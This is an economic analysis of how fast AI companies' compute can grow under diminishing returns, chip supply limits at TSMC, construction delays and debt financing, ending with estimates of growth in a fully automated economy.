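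Living standards depend on real output and how much people value it. A cut in the price of AI-written contracts helps the people who need them, even if it ruins the AI company's plans for another data center. It can also harm the paralegals who used to write the contracts, and a total for real output or consumer surplus doesn't show who gains and who loses.

Real output also matters more than revenue for research inside an AI company. If a chip can write and test three times as much code for experiments, researchers get the full increase whatever the code's market price. A lower market price makes research cheaper, because the company gives up $1,200 a month in revenue instead of $2,000 when it moves a chip from customers to research.

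But more output for research doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Korinek and McKelvey's index for training and research grows ninefold a year because physical compute roughly triples and algorithms need only about a third as much compute for the same result. How much research speeds up depends on whether researchers have enough good ideas and can run enough large experiments.

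## How much would falling returns slow growth financed by AI revenue?

In the AK model, a company's compute grows at the same rate however much of it there already is. With diminishing returns, the growth rate also depends on the size of the stock:

growth rate of compute = (s × A / p) × compute^(b − 1) − δ

As before, s is the share of revenue that the company spends on new compute, and δ is the share of its compute that it loses each year. Each year the company buys a number of units equal to its spending divided by p, the price of a unit of compute. Dividing that number by the compute it already has gives gross growth. A δ of 20% corresponds to a life of about five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic has agreed to lease Google's chips for the same length of time.

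The share s can be above 1 because companies can also spend money from investors and lenders. OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026 is about 1.4 times its revenue. The calculations below hold s fixed.

The table uses the company from the AK example, whose compute grew by 60% a year before losses and 40% after them. It shows what happens if A and p never change.

| Returns exponent | Gross growth after compute rises tenfold | Compared with the start | Net growth | Compute at which growth stops |
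|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 40% | never |
| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 18% | 243 times the start |
| 0.5 | 19% | 32% | −1% | 9 times the start |

Net growth falls by a larger percentage than gross growth because chips wear out at the same rate regardless of how much revenue they generate. At an exponent of 0.8, gross growth falls by 37% and net growth by more than half. At 0.5, the company's compute stops growing at nine times its original level.

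### Better models and cheaper chips

In practice, A rises as models improve and p falls as chips get cheaper. Suppose A / p grows at a rate g. Gross growth then rises at the rate g because of these improvements, and falls at (1 − b) times the growth rate of compute because of diminishing returns. The two cancel out when

long-run growth rate of compute = g / (1 − b)

If compute grows faster than this, growth slows because returns fall faster than the improvements can make up, and if compute grows more slowly, growth speeds up. Diminishing returns therefore limit the growth rate but don't end growth. With an exponent of exactly 1, there is no such limit, and any steady improvement accelerates growth. In that case, if A / p rose by 10% a year, the company's gross growth would go from 60% to more than 150% within ten years.

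The limit that the growth rate approaches does not depend on the reinvested share, s. A company that doubles s grows faster for a while, but its growth rate then returns to the same limit. It ends up with 4 times as much compute as it would otherwise have had if the exponent is 0.5, and 32 times as much if the exponent is 0.8. This is the Solow model's result about saving, in which a higher saving rate raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

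The limit can be a poor forecast for the next few years. Suppose again that A / p rises by 10% a year, continuously compounded. At an exponent of 0.5, the limit is 20% a year, and the company's growth falls from 40% to 26% after five years and 22% after ten. At an exponent of 0.95, the limit is 200% a year, and growth rises from 40% to 97% after ten years and 150% after twenty. Once growth is near the limit, the gap closes at a rate of g + (1 − b) × δ, which is 20% a year in the first case and 11% in the second.

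### Three futures that fit OpenAI's past

AI companies have grown much faster than the company in the example. OpenAI's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table gives the limit for the three combinations of exponent and model improvement that fit OpenAI's revenue, assuming that chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year.

| Yearly rise in revenue from better models | Exponent that fits | Limit if models keep improving | Limit if models stop improving |
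|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 4.1-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year |
| 25% | 0.66 | 4.1-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year |
| 100% | 0.32 | 4.1-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |

The third column is the same in every row because OpenAI's revenue per dollar of hardware hardly changed over those two years. Any exponent that fits this record implies that the record can continue, as long as models and chips keep improving as before. If models improve more slowly, compute could keep quadrupling every year or slow to 50% growth a year, depending on the exponent.

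The slowdown would take several years for a company that owns its chips. In the middle row, its compute would grow 3.6-fold in the first year after models stopped improving, 2.9-fold in the second, 2.4-fold in the fifth and 2.2-fold in the tenth. Growth would slow immediately for a company that rents by the hour, since the compute it can afford depends only on the current year's revenue and rent. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, but on contracts that last for years, so they would be somewhere in between.

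### When money grows faster than the supply of chips

The AI industry as a whole can't buy more chips without affecting their price, even though a single company can. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had outstripped what it could supply, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. In October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. When supply is this tight, some of AI companies' extra revenue goes to higher chip prices instead of more chips.

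A threefold yearly rise in AI labs' compute breaks down roughly into three factors:

3 ≈ 1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products)

Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The last factor, growth in AI's share of wafers, has to shrink because that share can't exceed 100%. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Going from 86% to 100% would increase AI's use of that output by only 16%. Better chips and new factories alone would give growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

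Some evidence suggests that supply could grow faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 2.5 million wafers at the 3- and 5-nanometer generations in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of more than half. AI chips may also have more room to expand into existing production than the 3-nanometer figures imply. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic chip production, according to Epoch AI.

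But these companies already used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. Chiam and colleagues point out that ordinary memory has become about as profitable, so AI companies would probably have to pay more to get memory makers to switch.

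New factories won't help much before 2028. TSMC has to build cleanrooms before it can install equipment, and Chiam and colleagues expect this delay to keep TSMC from fully meeting demand for two years. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but an additional 3-nanometer factory it announced in October won't start volume production until the first half of 2028.

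Growth in the supply of AI computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if their share of it rises. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years, and their compute could then grow only as fast as the total.

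### Falling returns and the price of chips

When supply limits the growth of compute, falling returns affect its price before they affect its growth. If the industry's compute can grow only 1.68-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2) and AI companies keep spending the same share of their revenue on it, the price of a unit of compute has to change until that money buys exactly the available supply. The table uses the three combinations that fit OpenAI's past and treats the whole industry as if it were OpenAI.

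| Exponent | Yearly change in the price of compute if models keep improving | If models stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | −9% | −9% |
| 0.66 | +5% | −16% |
| 0.32 | +41% | −30% |

The cost of a unit of compute falls by about 23% a year at the historical rate of improvement. In five of the six cases, the price falls more slowly than that or rises, so chipmakers and their suppliers earn more on each unit and have no reason to cut production. In the sixth case, which combines an exponent of 0.32 with no further improvement in models, the price falls faster than the cost, and demand would eventually hold growth below what factories could supply.

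Compute growth could therefore be a misleading sign of healthy returns for several years. If chips are scarce enough, AI companies will buy all of them whether the exponent is 0.8 or 0.5, and the difference will show up in chipmakers' profits.

### Construction delays and borrowed money

The growth equation assumes that money turns into working chips immediately. Even with constant returns, a delay between paying for chips and using them slows growth, because the company has to wait longer for the revenue that funds its next purchase. The company that grew by 40% a year would grow by only 26% with a one-year delay and by 20% with a two-year delay.

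Delays also tend to get longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, and four to five years to build a new cutting-edge chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the delay. If investors wait to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030. That forecast started from 2.2-fold yearly growth in OpenAI's compute spending. OpenAI planned to triple that spending in 2026, so investors have so far waited less than Epoch AI expected.

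Borrowing lets companies build before the revenue arrives. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Suppliers guaranteed much of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip financing, which Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5% on a riskier part without that guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

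Funding could become a limit later. Capital spending at the five largest cloud companies is growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, warn that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

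The amounts are also getting large relative to the world economy. Stewart says the cloud companies are on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have used up the compute they can take from others, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from 1% of world output, five doublings would bring investment to about a third of today's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

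### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

The limits on chip supply would loosen if AI and robots could build the factories, power plants and machines themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. The estimate uses US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables showing how much equipment each industry needs. Binder added the cost of replacing human workers with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

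Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. Robots and chips are a small part of the total, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would not change the result much. Binder assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself.

Getting there would take longer, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* calculates that the first doubling would take about five years if 13% of output went into automated production, roughly the share that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

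A yearly doubling would not be much faster than the current growth of AI hardware. Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in new computing power is 2.5-fold, which would be about 1.8-fold without the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips. AI hardware can grow that fast today because it still uses a small part of the world's output and can draw on the rest.

Binder's result also can't be used to forecast AI revenue. The tables assume that doubling the inputs doubles the output (a returns exponent of 1), and they measure physical output rather than what buyers would pay for it. The fastest-growing economy mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and more factories, so it uses most of its output itself, while an AI lab that relies on revenue needs outside customers.

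The result therefore depends on owners wanting to keep expanding. Binder argues that competition between companies and between countries would push owners to reinvest most of their output. If they reinvested only half, output and the goods and services available to people would both double every 20 months. Binder doesn't expect people to run out of things to want soon, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But an economy of today's size that doubled every 20 months would grow tenfold in about five and a half years.
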